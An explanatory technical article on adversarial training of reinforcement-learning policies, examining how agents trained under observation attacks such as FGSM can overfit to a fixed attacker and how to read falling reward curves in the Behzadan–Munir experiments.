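# Overfitting to the attack in adversarially trained reinforcement-learning policies, and what a falling reward curve shows

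## Training a policy on perturbed inputs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Adversarial training is a variant meant to make the agent hold up when its inputs are wrong. While the agent learns, a second program, the attacker, makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the agent's inputs. The agent may overfit to the attack, which means it learns a response that earns high reward under the training attack but fails on clean inputs or under a held-out attack (one not used in training).

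### The basic terms, on a cart and a pole

CartPole is a small control task that many people use as a first exercise. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top. At each time step the agent receives an observation made up of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The agent then pushes the cart left or right and earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. The episode ends when the pole tips about 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart leaves the track, or, in the common version, after 500 steps.

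A policy π is a rule that turns an observation x into probabilities over actions, π(a | x). In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network, and training changes its weights θ. The return is the total reward of one episode, which in CartPole is the number of steps before the pole falls. Training algorithms usually maximise the discounted return, Σ γᵗ rₜ, where a factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onward if the agent keeps following its policy, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a.

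A learning curve plots return against the amount of training. An untrained CartPole agent drops the pole after about twenty steps, and its curve climbs towards 500 as it trains. Training with an attacker requires a second curve, because the same weights can earn very different returns with and without the attack. The clean return is the total reward per episode when nobody perturbs the inputs, and the attacked return is that total while the training attack is running.

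### Observation attacks and the fast gradient sign method

An observation attack changes the agent's input without directly changing the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The attacker replaces the true state s with ν(s), which must come from a permitted set B(s) of nearby states. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the environment transitions from the true s. In CartPole, for example, the pole might lean slightly right while the agent's input shows it leaning slightly left. The agent then pushes the wrong way, and the real pole falls further. If the false observation doesn't change the action, the attack has no effect on the episode. Attacks on the dynamics, such as pushing the cart or changing the friction, are a separate family.

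The commonest way to compute such a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, carried it over to policies:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The agent then receives x + η in place of x. Here J is a loss, ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the input, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an observation (under FGSM, to any single number in it). The sign function keeps only the direction of each component of the gradient, so each number in the observation moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear function wᵀx, this is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget, because each coordinate contributes as much as it can. A neural network is not linear, but FGSM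 approximates it as linear near x.

Computing a classifier's loss requires a correct label, but a policy's observations have none. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy is already good and treated the action it gives the most weight as correct. They defined J as the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on that action, so raising J makes the action less likely.

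An invented CartPole policy pushes right with probability σ(wᵀx), where σ is the logistic function and w = (0.1, 0.5, 8, 2). The cart is standing still at the centre, with the pole leaning right by 0.02 radians and falling at 0.05 radians per second. Then wᵀx = 0.26 and the policy pushes right with probability 0.56, which is the sensible choice. FGSM with ε = 0.03 subtracts 0.03 from all four numbers in the observation. The reported angle is now 0.01 radians to the left, wᵀx drops to −0.058, and the policy is more likely to push left than right. Using a single ε for the whole observation is awkward because an error of 0.03 is trivial in the cart's position but serious in the pole's angle. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, suggests a separate ε for each feature when inputs are on different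 scales.

Changes to images can be far smaller. Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and in many cases ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Converting the input to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase a change that small. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than random noise of the same size.

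The budget limits how far the attacker can move an observation. To control how often the attacker does so, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) uses an attack probability p. The attacker perturbs each observation with probability p, so at p = 1 it attacks on every step.

### The objective

Adversarial training aims at the policy whose worst case is best:

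max over π of [ min over ν of E( Σ γᵗ rₜ ) ], with ν(s) in B(s) and actions drawn from π(a | ν(s))

The inner part finds the permitted attacker that leaves a given policy with the least reward. The outer part picks the policy for which this minimum is highest. The order matters because the worst attacker may differ from one policy to another.

Practical attacks only approximate the inner minimum. FGSM lowers the probability of one action at one step, which does not necessarily lower the return of the whole episode. Schott and colleagues allow for this in their version of the objective, where the attacker minimises its own objective, which may be the agent's reward or a measure of how far the policy's output has shifted.

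The objective can also lower clean return without any overfitting. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state environment in which the best policy for clean inputs earns no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random is immune to the attacker and earns some. They also proved that under the strongest attacker there may be no policy that is best in every state. Schott and colleagues point out that if the set of permitted perturbations is extremely large, training ends up at a policy that gives every action equal probability. So a policy that solves the max-min problem may do worse on clean inputs than an ordinary one, and a modest drop in clean return is weak evidence about whether anything went wrong and, if so, what.

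### Fixed, recomputed and co-trained attackers

A fixed attacker is the simplest to run. In the procedure that Schott and colleagues describe, the experimenter first trains an agent π₁ without any attack. If the attacker is itself a learned policy, the experimenter trains it against π₁ until it stops improving and then freezes it. If the attack uses gradients, the experimenter freezes a copy of π₁ and takes every gradient through that copy. The loop is then:

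1. The environment produces an observation and the frozen attacker perturbs it.
2. The agent acts on the perturbed observation and collects its reward.
3. After a batch of experience, the training algorithm updates the agent.
4. The loop repeats, with the attacker untouched.

The perturbation still differs from one observation to the next. What stays the same is the rule that produces it.

Holding the attacker fixed removes the inner minimum. The agent then faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in an unusual environment, and training optimizes the return under that particular attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, proved that this is a partially observed decision problem, in which the current observation no longer determines the state and a memory of earlier observations can help. They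 used the example of a small grid with a goal and some traps, where the attacker may report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. The attacker could repeatedly steer an agent into a trap if it followed the policy that is optimal on clean inputs. They then solved for the best policy against that same attacker, held fixed, and found that it needed a memory of only eight states and earned close to the full reward.

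An agent that has fitted a fixed attack should get a higher return under that attack, so fitting the attack is an odd explanation for a fall in that return.

A recomputed attack changes only the first step of the loop, where the attacker now takes its gradients through the agent's current weights. Behzadan and Munir used this method, which requires access to those weights but no knowledge of rewards or dynamics. The attacker has no parameters of its own to train, and its attack adapts as the agent's weights change. Schott and colleagues classify this arrangement as co-training, using the same template without the attacker's updates. Some algorithms draw their training batches from a replay buffer, the store of past experience. If the buffer holds perturbed observations, some of them were aimed at weights that the agent no longer has, so a batch can contain attacks computed against several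 versions of the agent. Zhang and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that simply putting adversarial states into the buffer makes training unstable and the agent worse in most environments, or else adds little protection against strong attacks. Failing to learn can also lower the reward curve, but it is a separate problem from overfitting to the attack.

A co-trained attacker is a second learned policy. In the 2021 method of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker's network outputs a change to the observation, the program clips that change to the budget, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between updating the agent with the attacker held fixed and updating the attacker with the agent held fixed. A learned attacker can do much more damage than random noise. An ordinary agent for a simulated four-legged walker averaged a return of 5,687 on clean inputs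 and 5,261 under random noise, but −872 under an attacker trained against it with the same budget, which means that the walker was moving backwards.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Pinto and colleagues, had already used the alternating scheme, with an attacker that changes the environment and not the observations. *UACER* (2025), which builds on that scheme, sets out to solve its training instability. Schott and colleagues attribute this instability to the relative speed at which the agent and attacker change. If the attacker changes too fast, the agent has nothing stable to learn from. If the agent trains too long against one version of the attacker, it is in effect training against a fixed attacker, so it overfits to that version and loses what it had learned against earlier ones.

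### Three meanings of "constant"

A phrase such as "training under constant attack" can describe three different settings, and much confusion about overfitting starts here.

A "constant" attack may be one in which the attacker perturbs every observation (p = 1), which Behzadan and Munir call a contiguous attack. It may also be one in which the attacker never changes while the agent learns, which is what Schott and colleagues mean by "constant adversary". Or it may be one in which the experimenter keeps the attack strength, ε, fixed. According to Schott and colleagues, most work fixes ε, choosing the value by a grid search over several candidates, though some methods raise or lower it as the agent improves.

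The three settings are independent. Behzadan and Munir's runs at p = 1 perturb every observation with a constant budget of 0.004, but the attack changes with the agent's weights. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) computes FGSM or a multi-step relative of it against a frozen baseline policy, but perturbs only a fraction of each training batch. The learned attacker of the 2021 paper perturbs every step within a fixed budget and keeps changing. A bad result at p = 1 is therefore evidence about fixed attackers only if the attacker was also fixed.

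### The claim in the survey

Schott and colleagues describe two ways an adversarially trained agent can overfit. Frequent attacks can overwhelm the agent and make it "overfit to the adversarial environment, neglecting performance in normal conditions", while rare attacks may put too little pressure on it to make it resilient (section 6.3.2). An agent trained against a fixed attacker can also overfit to that attacker's perturbations, "as a kind of reward hacking", and may stay vulnerable to other or stronger attacks (section 6.1.2).

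Schott and colleagues support neither statement with an experiment or a citation. The works they cite in section 6.3.2 concern attacks at a few well-chosen moments, developed for stealth and efficiency, and they suggest that the same techniques might help to balance training. The citations in section 6.1.2 show where others have used or discussed fixed attackers. Three are from supervised learning, and the one from reinforcement learning is the paper by Pinto and colleagues, whose own algorithm alternates between training the policy and training the attacker. Both statements are plausible, but as they stand they are expert opinion.

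Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) also remark, in *RoAd-RL*, that adversarial training may generalise poorly to unseen attacks. Their benchmark runs 192 combinations of attack and defence, but it does not test this claim because all the defences filter the observations of an already trained policy. An early result is mild evidence against this claim. Kos and Song retrained an agent with FGSM perturbations on every frame and found that it also withstood FGSM perturbations much larger or smaller than those in training, so it had not fitted itself to one value of ε. But they used FGSM for both training and testing, so the result does not show how the agent would fare against another kind of attack.

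The survey's two statements also imply different losses. If attack frequency is the cause, clean return should fall, and fall further as p rises. If the fixed attacker is the cause, return should fall under held-out attacks, and letting the attacker adapt should reduce that loss. Neither statement implies a lower return under the training attack. Separating the two explanations requires varying p with the same type of attacker, then varying the attacker at the same p. Behzadan and Munir varied p with a recomputed attack, so their curves are evidence about frequency but don't test the effect of a fixed attacker.

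## How a policy comes to fit the attack instead of the task

### A left-right task with a fixed attacker

A task with ten steps and two possible answers is enough to produce the failure. At each step the environment picks left or right by a fair coin toss and shows the agent an observation that reads "left" or "right". The agent, which has no memory, answers left or right and earns 1 if it names the side the environment picked. On clean inputs the observation is always correct, so an agent that repeats it earns 10. A fixed attacker flips the observation with probability p at each step, whatever the policy does.

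A single number, d, is enough to work out the expected return of any policy in this task. It is the chance that the agent answers "left" when the observation reads "left", minus the chance that it answers "left" when the observation reads "right". A policy that obeys the observation has d = 1, a policy that inverts it has d = −1, and a policy that ignores it has d = 0. The expected returns are:

clean return = 5(1 + d)

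attacked return = 5(1 + (1 − 2p)d)

On clean inputs, the agent is right with probability (1 + d)/2 at each of the ten steps. A flip changes this probability to (1 − d)/2, so averaging over flipped and unflipped steps replaces d with (1 − p)d − pd = (1 − 2p)d.

The attacked return is a straight line in d, so it is highest at one end. The line slopes upwards when p is below 0.5, which makes obeying best, and downwards when p is above 0.5, which makes inverting best. At exactly 0.5 the observation carries no information and every policy earns 5 under attack, so the reward favours neither keeping the old behaviour nor changing it.

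When p = 0.8, a policy that has learned to obey on clean inputs earns 10 until the attack begins and then 2, before any of its weights change. Training then moves d from 1 to −1, which raises the attacked return from 2 to 8 and lowers the clean return from 10 to 0. The attacked return stops at 8 because the attacker leaves one in five observations unchanged, and an inverting policy gets those wrong. The initial drop therefore measures the attack's damage, and all of the overfitting happens while the attacked return is rising.

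The climb may start slowly. Suppose the policy obeys with probability q, where q is a logistic function of a single weight, and training follows the gradient of the expected return. The attacked return is 8 − 6q, and its gradient with respect to the weight is −6q(1 − q). That is about −0.06 for a policy that obeys 99% of the time and −1.5 for one that obeys half the time. A confident policy's return can therefore stay near 2 for a long time before the policy starts to invert, so a flat stretch after the drop doesn't show that the agent can't learn the attack.

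At p = 0.4, the obedient policy's return drops from 10 to 6 when the attack begins. Inverting would earn only 4, so the policy keeps obeying and its clean return stays at 10. It hasn't overfitted, but it hasn't become more robust, because no policy can earn more than 6 when four in ten observations are wrong.

An attacker that flips every observation (p = 1) is the easiest to fit. The flips destroy no information, because "left" always means right, so a policy that inverts its observations earns a perfect 10 under attack but 0 on clean inputs.

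*Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) derives the condition p < 0.5 for deep Q-learning by a different route. In this kind of task, however, the threshold depends on the number of options and on how predictable the errors are. With four directions and an attacker that substitutes one of the other three at random, obeying remains best up to p = 0.75. If the attacker always turns the direction a quarter turn clockwise, the threshold is 0.5 again, because the agent can undo a predictable error.

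### Blind compensation

The inverting policy corrects for the attack without checking whether the attack is present, which can be called blind compensation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a physical example, in which a robot learns to walk east while an adversary pushes it with wind from the north or the south. If the adversary is fixed and deterministic, the robot can learn the right counter-push for each state, but it will keep pushing after the wind stops and may become unstable. Making the wind random helps little. The robot can still cancel a slightly random wind, and a very random wind averages out, so neither prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that might come from either side.

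Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the idea from the windy-walk thought experiment on simulated robots. Their adversary was a learned policy that added its own action, limited to a quarter of the robot's range, to the robot's action. After training, they swapped adversaries between runs that differed only in their random seed. Agents earned high returns against the adversary they had trained with and very low returns against an adversary from any other run. Agents that had each trained against three adversaries kept their returns under the same swap. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because those adversaries were weaker, though the agents also did better when the robot's mass and friction changed.

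This is good evidence of overfitting to an attacker. Unlike in the left-right task, the attack was on actions rather than observations, and the swap measured the loss under held-out attacks rather than on clean inputs. These adversaries kept learning throughout, so co-training does not automatically prevent overfitting. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, describe the same pattern in earlier work on two-player games, where adversarial training protected an agent against one particular opponent but left it vulnerable to new ones. They conjecture that the agent had met too few kinds of opponent.

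The clean return does not always collapse as it does in the left-right task. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), adversarial training almost halved the number of times an attacker steered the agent to the wrong goal. Without attacks, the agent reached only slightly fewer of its proper goals than before. Inverting is an extreme case because in the left-right task every correct response to the attack is wrong for a clean input. In most control tasks, the correct responses to attacked and clean inputs overlap a good deal.

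Memory could remove the conflict. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues had none, so they could not work out which adversary they were facing. An agent with memory in the left-right task could obey on the first step, keep obeying if that earns a reward, and invert for the rest of the episode if it doesn't. It would earn 9 against an attacker that flips everything and 10 on clean inputs. But if every training episode is under attack, always inverting earns 10, so training will lead to that policy rather than the one that checks.

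### When flipped observations carry a marker

Now suppose that each flipped observation carries a visible marker, such as an extra number that is 1 after a flip and 0 otherwise. A policy can invert the marked observations and use the rest unchanged. It then earns 10 both on clean inputs and under the attack, at any value of p. These are the two returns that people would most naturally compare, and the policy is completely successful by both.

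The same policy earns 0 against an attacker that flips every observation and leaves no marker. An ordinary policy that trusts its observations would also earn 0 there, so the adversarial training has done no harm, but it has given no protection beyond the one attack. Because the policy has learned to recognise the marker, it would also wrongly invert a correct observation that happened to carry it.

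Whether an agent learns this rule depends on what it sees in training. At p = 0.8, a fifth of the observations are unmarked and correct. A policy that inverts everything loses reward on these, so reading the marker earns a higher attacked return. At p = 1, every training observation carries the marker, so a policy that reads it and a policy that always inverts both earn an attacked return of 10. No amount of training under that attack can separate them, even though their clean returns are 10 and 0 respectively.

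Real perturbations aren't labeled, but they can leave traces in the observations. In CartPole, an FGSM step could make the reported position disagree with the reported velocity, and an agent that sees several consecutive observations could in principle detect the mismatch. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that image classifiers can fit the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, an effect called label leaking.

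### When the attacker responds to the policy

A different attacker knows the policy, may flip any observation it likes, and flips only when doing so lowers the reward. If the policy obeys, this attacker flips every observation and the policy earns 0. If the policy inverts, the attacker does nothing and the policy again earns 0. For a general policy:

worst-case return = 5(1 − |d|)

The maximum is at d = 0, where the agent's answer doesn't depend on the observation. The agent might toss a coin or always answer "left", and either way it earns 5 under attack and 5 on clean inputs.

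Recomputing the attack from the agent's current weights is not enough to prevent overfitting. The FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues, for example, can be recomputed at every step, but it only tries to change the action the agent would have chosen on the clean input. It flips the observation for both an obedient policy and an inverting one, because flipping changes the action in either case. It is therefore equivalent to a fixed attacker that always flips. The inverting policy would choose the wrong action on the clean input, and with only two actions, changing the wrong one makes it right, so the policy earns 10 under this attack. Such an attack does harm only while the action the policy prefers on the clean input is correct, which stops being true once the agent has begun to fit the attack. An attacker that minimised the reward itself would stop flipping at that point. The difference may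 matter less in a task with more than two actions, because replacing one wrong action with another doesn't usually help the agent.

### Overfitting and the price of worst-case training

An agent that guesses has lost half its clean return. It would be easy to call this overfitting too, since the loss appeared during adversarial training. The returns of the four policies show why it is something else:

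| Policy | Clean | Unmarked flips, p = 0.8 | Marked flips, p = 0.8 | Worst permitted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every observation | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Invert every observation | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Invert only marked observations | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Ignore the observation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worst permitted attacker may flip any observation or leave it alone, and may add or omit the marker. Blind compensation and signature recognition do well against the fixed attacker used in training but earn nothing against this one, so they do badly on the max-min objective. Guessing is the exact solution to that objective. It doesn't exploit any habit of the attacker, so a held-out attack cannot lower its return, and training for longer or against a wider range of attackers would not change the policy.

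Guessing's low clean return follows from the worst-case objective, although a policy that does well under attack and badly on clean inputs could still be said to fit the definition of overfitting. If an attacker may show either observation in either state, the agent can't rely on the observation, and the attacker can make any policy that relies on it earn less than 5. An experimenter who wants a higher clean return has to limit the attacker or give clean return some weight in the objective. Blind compensation, by contrast, can be remedied with a better attacker, which removes the reward for inverting.

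The three-state environment of Zhang and colleagues has the same trade-off. At a discount factor of 0.99, the return of the best clean policy falls from 100 to 0 under the worst attacker, while the random policy's return stays at 50. They also proved that an attacker can lower any policy's return by at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause (measured by total variation distance, which for two actions is the change in the probability of either one). In the left-right task, the loss is exactly proportional to this change. For a policy with d between 0 and 1, the attacker changes the probabilities by d and lowers the return by 10d. A policy with d = 0 loses nothing to the attacker, but its clean return is only 5.

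How much robustness harms performance on the task depends on the budget. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this in image classifiers. If the budget is larger than the smallest change that turns one digit into another, a classifier that resists every perturbation within the budget has to give both digits the same label. The paper tests a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that it resists changes of up to 0.4 per pixel on 87% of test images. When images were altered by hand within that limit so that people read a different digit, the classifier's label matched theirs on only 12% of the images. The guarantee held, but it forced the classifier to ignore changes that turned one digit into another. CartPole has a similar limit. When the pole leans by less than the budget, an agent facing the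 worst attacker cannot tell from the observed angle which way the pole is leaning. With a budget of 0.001 radians, it could tell at almost every angle.

Comparing an agent's return under attack with its return on clean inputs helps to tell the cases apart. The attacker is normally allowed to leave the observation unchanged, so a policy's worst-case return cannot exceed its clean return. If an agent earns more under the training attack than on clean inputs, as the inverting policy does with 8 against 0, the training attack is no longer the worst one for that agent, because leaving the observations unchanged would do more damage. This is a warning sign of overfitting, not proof. In 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, a four-legged walker earned 4,292 on clean inputs and 4,986 under random noise, although it had been trained with a penalty on changes in its actions and no attacker.

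Those tests also show that, in realistic control tasks, adversarial training can reduce performance without attack and fail to make the policy more robust. The table gives results for the walker and for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. "Worst" is the lowest return under six types of attack, including one by an attacker trained against that particular agent.

| Training | Runner, clean | Runner, worst | Walker, clean | Walker, worst |
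|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Penalty on changes in the agent's actions | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Adversarial training with a weaker, gradient-based attack | 5,241 | 447 | 3,469 | −672 |

The runner trained with the penalty lost half its clean return, but its return hardly varied between attacks, so it had not fitted any of them. It had become less responsive to its input, which protected it against attacks it had not encountered in training. The adversarially trained walker lost 39% of its clean return and did almost as badly under the worst attack as the ordinary walker. A tradeoff between clean return and robustness doesn't explain this loss, because the walker had hardly become more robust. Either overfitting to the weaker attack or unstable training would explain the result. The walker's return under the training attack would help to distinguish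 them, since it should be high if the walker overfitted.

Some of the runner's loss was avoidable. Zhang and colleagues gave another runner a memory and trained it with both a learned attacker and a penalty on changes in its actions. It earned 6,157 on clean inputs and 4,806 in the worst case, both higher than the runner trained with the penalty alone. Much of that runner's 3,485 loss in clean return therefore came from the training method rather than the objective. The unavoidable loss is the clean return that the policy with the best worst-case return gives up, and outside small examples nobody knows what that policy is. On a third task, a two-legged walker with a smaller budget, the penalty did not visibly reduce the clean return, which was 4,487 with it and 4,472 without. The worst-case return rose from 1,086 to 2,908 with the penalty.

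### What a deep network adds

So far we have assumed that a policy can respond to each observation separately, like a lookup table. But a neural network uses the same weights for every observation, so training on perturbed inputs can change what the agent does on clean inputs it no longer sees.

A single-layer policy with three weights shows this in the marked version of the left-right task. It answers "right" when wx + um + c is positive, where x is 1 if the observation is "right" and −1 if it is "left", and m is 1 if the marker is present and 0 otherwise. An obedient policy has a positive w, with u and c at zero. When it is trained at p = 1, every observation is marked. Only w connects the answer to the reported side, so the policy can invert its answers to marked observations only by making w negative. This also inverts its answers to unmarked observations, and with u and c still near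 zero, the clean return falls to 0. A lookup table would have kept its old answers for unmarked observations and still earned 10 on clean inputs.

At p = 0.8 the policy does see some unmarked observations, but the same network can't learn to handle both kinds correctly. Obeying when m = 0 and inverting when m = 1 is the exclusive-or function, which no single-layer network can compute. The best it can do is invert the marked observations and give one fixed answer to all the unmarked ones, for example with the score 2 − x − 2m. That policy earns 9 under attack and 5 on clean inputs, whereas a network with one hidden layer could earn 10 on both. The small network's clean return is lower because the attack covers most of its training data, so training fits its limited capacity to the marked observations, where most of the reward is.

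Mądry and colleagues found that limited capacity can cause a loss of accuracy that looks like a necessary result of worst-case training. When they trained small image classifiers against a strong multi-step attack, the networks learned to predict one fixed class for every image, though ordinary training had made the same networks accurate. The worst-case objective did not require this, since a larger network reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks in their tests. So an agent that ignores its input may have solved the worst-case problem, or it may be too small to solve it. Training a larger network with the same budget can show which, provided that the larger network trains properly.

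Unlike an attack on an image classifier, an attack on a reinforcement-learning agent can change which states the agent practises in, as well as what it sees there. This doesn't happen in the left-right task, where the agent's answers have no influence on which side comes next. In CartPole, however, a wrong push tips the pole, and the agent then has to act from a position it might never have reached without the attack. An agent under constant heavy attack may spend most of its training with the pole already falling and get little practice at keeping a steady pole upright for hundreds of steps. Its clean return could then fall even if it had learned no trick against the attacker.

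A policy can also have the opposite problem, where it does badly under attack because it had too little exposure to attacks in training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) varies how often an adversary acts while the agent collects its training data. With no adversary during data collection, the HalfCheetah runner performed well on clean inputs but deteriorated sharply under strong attacks. Schott and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that add a worst-case penalty but collect all their experience in the unperturbed environment, because the agent never explores some of the states that an attack could push it into. A test under a held-out attack might not distinguish this weakness from overfitting to one attack.

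The change in states also affects a fixed attacker. Schott and colleagues point out that perturbations aimed at the original policy may do little to the retrained one. A learned attacker may also behave unpredictably in states it never saw in training. The agent's return under attack can then rise because the attacker has stopped working. For instance, a walking robot might settle into an unusual gait that keeps it in states where the frozen attacker does little harm. The gait would earn a high return against that attacker, but a new attacker trained against the gait could bring the return back down.

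## What happens when some or all observations are attacked

Two early papers supply most of the evidence on attack frequency. Behzadan and Munir trained agents on two Atari games, began attacking them once they played well, and varied the attack probability p. Behzadan and Hsu repeated the experiment on CartPole and derived a limit on p. In both papers, the agents recovered when p was 0.2 or 0.4, but not when it was 0.8 or 1.

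### Breakout and Pong

Behzadan and Munir used deep Q-networks (DQNs) to play Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks, and Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A DQN takes the last four frames and estimates Q(s, a) for every action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The network trains on random batches from a replay buffer, where each record holds an observation, an action, the reward and the next observation.

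The attacker can change the pixels but not the score. It recomputes the FGSM perturbation from the network's current weights, with ε = 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this is about one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image, too small for a person to notice. The agent keeps training during the attack, so the perturbed frames go into the buffer.

The attacks began when the return had levelled off or nearly had. When p was 0.2 or 0.4, the return fell almost steadily to a minimum and then climbed back towards its old level. When p was 0.8 or 1, it fell and had not recovered by the end of the runs. The pattern was the same in both games, although the Pong runs were longer.

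Each point on these curves averages the latest 100 episodes, so even an instant drop in return would appear as a decline lasting 100 episodes. Only a longer decline means that training was making the agent worse. Each curve also shows return under attack at its own value of p. An agent at p = 0.8 receives four times as many perturbed frames as one at p = 0.2, so its curve would probably be lower even if both had learned equally well. Whether a curve turns upwards is therefore more informative than its height.

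### Tests after training

Clean return is a fairer comparison because every agent plays under the same conditions. On clean inputs, the agents trained at p = 0.2 and 0.4 did almost as well as the original policy, while those trained at 0.8 and 1 did far worse. Since the attack was off, the poor performance at high p came from the learned weights.

Behzadan and Munir also tested every agent with FGSM on all its observations, at the same ε as in training. They concluded that adversarially trained policies withstood this attack better than policies trained without one. They plotted the return for each p but stated no numbers, and their conclusion doesn't separate the agents that recovered from those that did not. A year later, in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, Behzadan and Munir (2018) made a narrower claim about the same test, that the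 agents that had recovered did almost as well under attack as "the unperturbed agents".

That phrase has two possible meanings. If the unperturbed agents are ordinary agents that also face the attack, adversarial training had no benefit, which contradicts the 2017 paper. If they are ordinary agents playing on clean inputs, the protection was nearly complete. The result is stated too loosely to rank the four values of p, and it is least informative about 0.8 and 1. FGSM was also not a held-out attack here, because the agents had trained against the same method with the same budget, although those from the lower-p runs faced it more often in testing than in training.

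The experiment also compared two exploration methods. Under epsilon-greedy exploration (this epsilon is unrelated to the perturbation budget), the agent occasionally takes a random action. NoisyNet instead adds noise to the network's weights. In the runs at 0.2 and 0.4, the epsilon-greedy agents' reward fell less, while the NoisyNet agents' reward reached its minimum sooner. The epsilon-greedy agents also did better in the attacked tests. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the longer decline exposed these agents to a wider variety of perturbed states. But the 2018 survey describes another comparison by the same two researchers, in which NoisyNet agents were more resilient both during and after training. That comparison used three Atari games and a different training-time attack. The exploration method clearly matters, but these results don't show which one is better.

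### How attacked experience changes what a DQN learns

Behzadan and Munir propose that recovery starts at the turning point because the buffer then holds enough perturbed experience for random batches to represent it. On this explanation alone, the agent at p = 0.8 should have recovered sooner than the agent at p = 0.2, because perturbed frames enter its buffer four times as fast. Something else must hold learning back when p is high.

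Behzadan and Hsu looked for it in the temporal-difference error, the quantity that a DQN trains to reduce:

δ = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms are the target, which combines the reward the agent just received with the network's own estimate of the next state's value. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the average target for that observation and action.

An attack causes the buffer to store different outcomes for the same observation and action. Suppose the CartPole agent observes that the pole is leaning slightly left and pushes left. The push rights the pole if the observation is true, but makes it fall faster if the pole is leaning slightly right and the attacker has altered the observation.

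Let f be the share of these records that come from attacked steps. Write T₀ for the average target when the reading is true and T₁ for the average when it is false. In a simplified form of Behzadan and Hsu's equation, the expected error is

E(δ) = [T₀ − Q] + f · (T₁ − T₀)

The term in brackets is the error without an attack, and the last term is the bias that attacked experience adds. With made-up values of 80 for T₀ and 60 for T₁, the bias is −4 when f is 0.2, −8 when it is 0.4, and −16 when it is 0.8. The bias also spreads to earlier estimates, because the lowered estimate becomes part of the target for the agent's previous observation.

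Behzadan and Hsu then ask when this bias shrinks as training continues. They require the probability of drawing a clean record that begins with a given state to rise from one iteration to the next. If the attacker only wants to change the action and batches are drawn uniformly from the buffer, they reduce this to requiring that the probability of drawing a clean record exceed p, which they read as p < 0.5.

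### Does the derivation hold?

The reduction is the weak step, because the original requirement fails at every p above zero, including 0.2 and 0.4, where the agents recovered. When the attack begins, the buffer contains only clean records. Attacked records then replace some of them, so the clean share falls from 1 to 1 − p and stays there. Individual states may be exceptions, because the agent can start to visit some of them more often, but the clean share of the whole buffer never rises.

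The condition p < 0.5 means that clean records outnumber attacked ones. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the bias grows in proportion to f, with no special change at one half. The action that looks best can change at some value of f, which depends on how much each action is worth. To continue the example, suppose pushing right is worth 70 when the reading is true and 75 when it is false. Pushing left then averages 80 − 20f and pushing right averages 70 + 5f, so pushing right becomes the better choice once f exceeds 0.4. With other values, the switch would happen at a different f or not at all.

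It is hard to call this a bias, because for an agent without memory that has to keep acting under the attack, the mixed average is roughly the correct value of a push to the left when the input is "slightly left". An agent that learned these averages well would choose the actions with the highest return under the attack. At high p, its clean return should fall and its attacked return should recover, as with the inverting policy in the left-right task. But attacked return did not recover in the experiments, so the derivation could explain the fall in clean return but not the low training curves.

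The assumptions don't quite match the experiments either, because the derivation assumes an attacker that always changes the action, whereas FGSM sometimes fails. If FGSM succeeded 60% of the time, p = 0.8 would change the action on 48% of steps, just under the supposed limit. Behzadan and Hsu note that their theoretical attacker differs from one that computes adversarial examples.

The assumption of uniform sampling is a second mismatch, because the parameter tables in their paper list prioritized replay, which draws records with large temporal-difference errors more often. Attacked records may well have larger errors, since their outcomes contradict what the network has learned. If each attacked record were three times as likely to be drawn as a clean one, then at p = 0.4 attacked records would make up two thirds of a batch. An agent that recovered under those conditions would be evidence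 against the majority rule. This matters only if the attack runs used the settings in the tables, which the paper doesn't make explicit.

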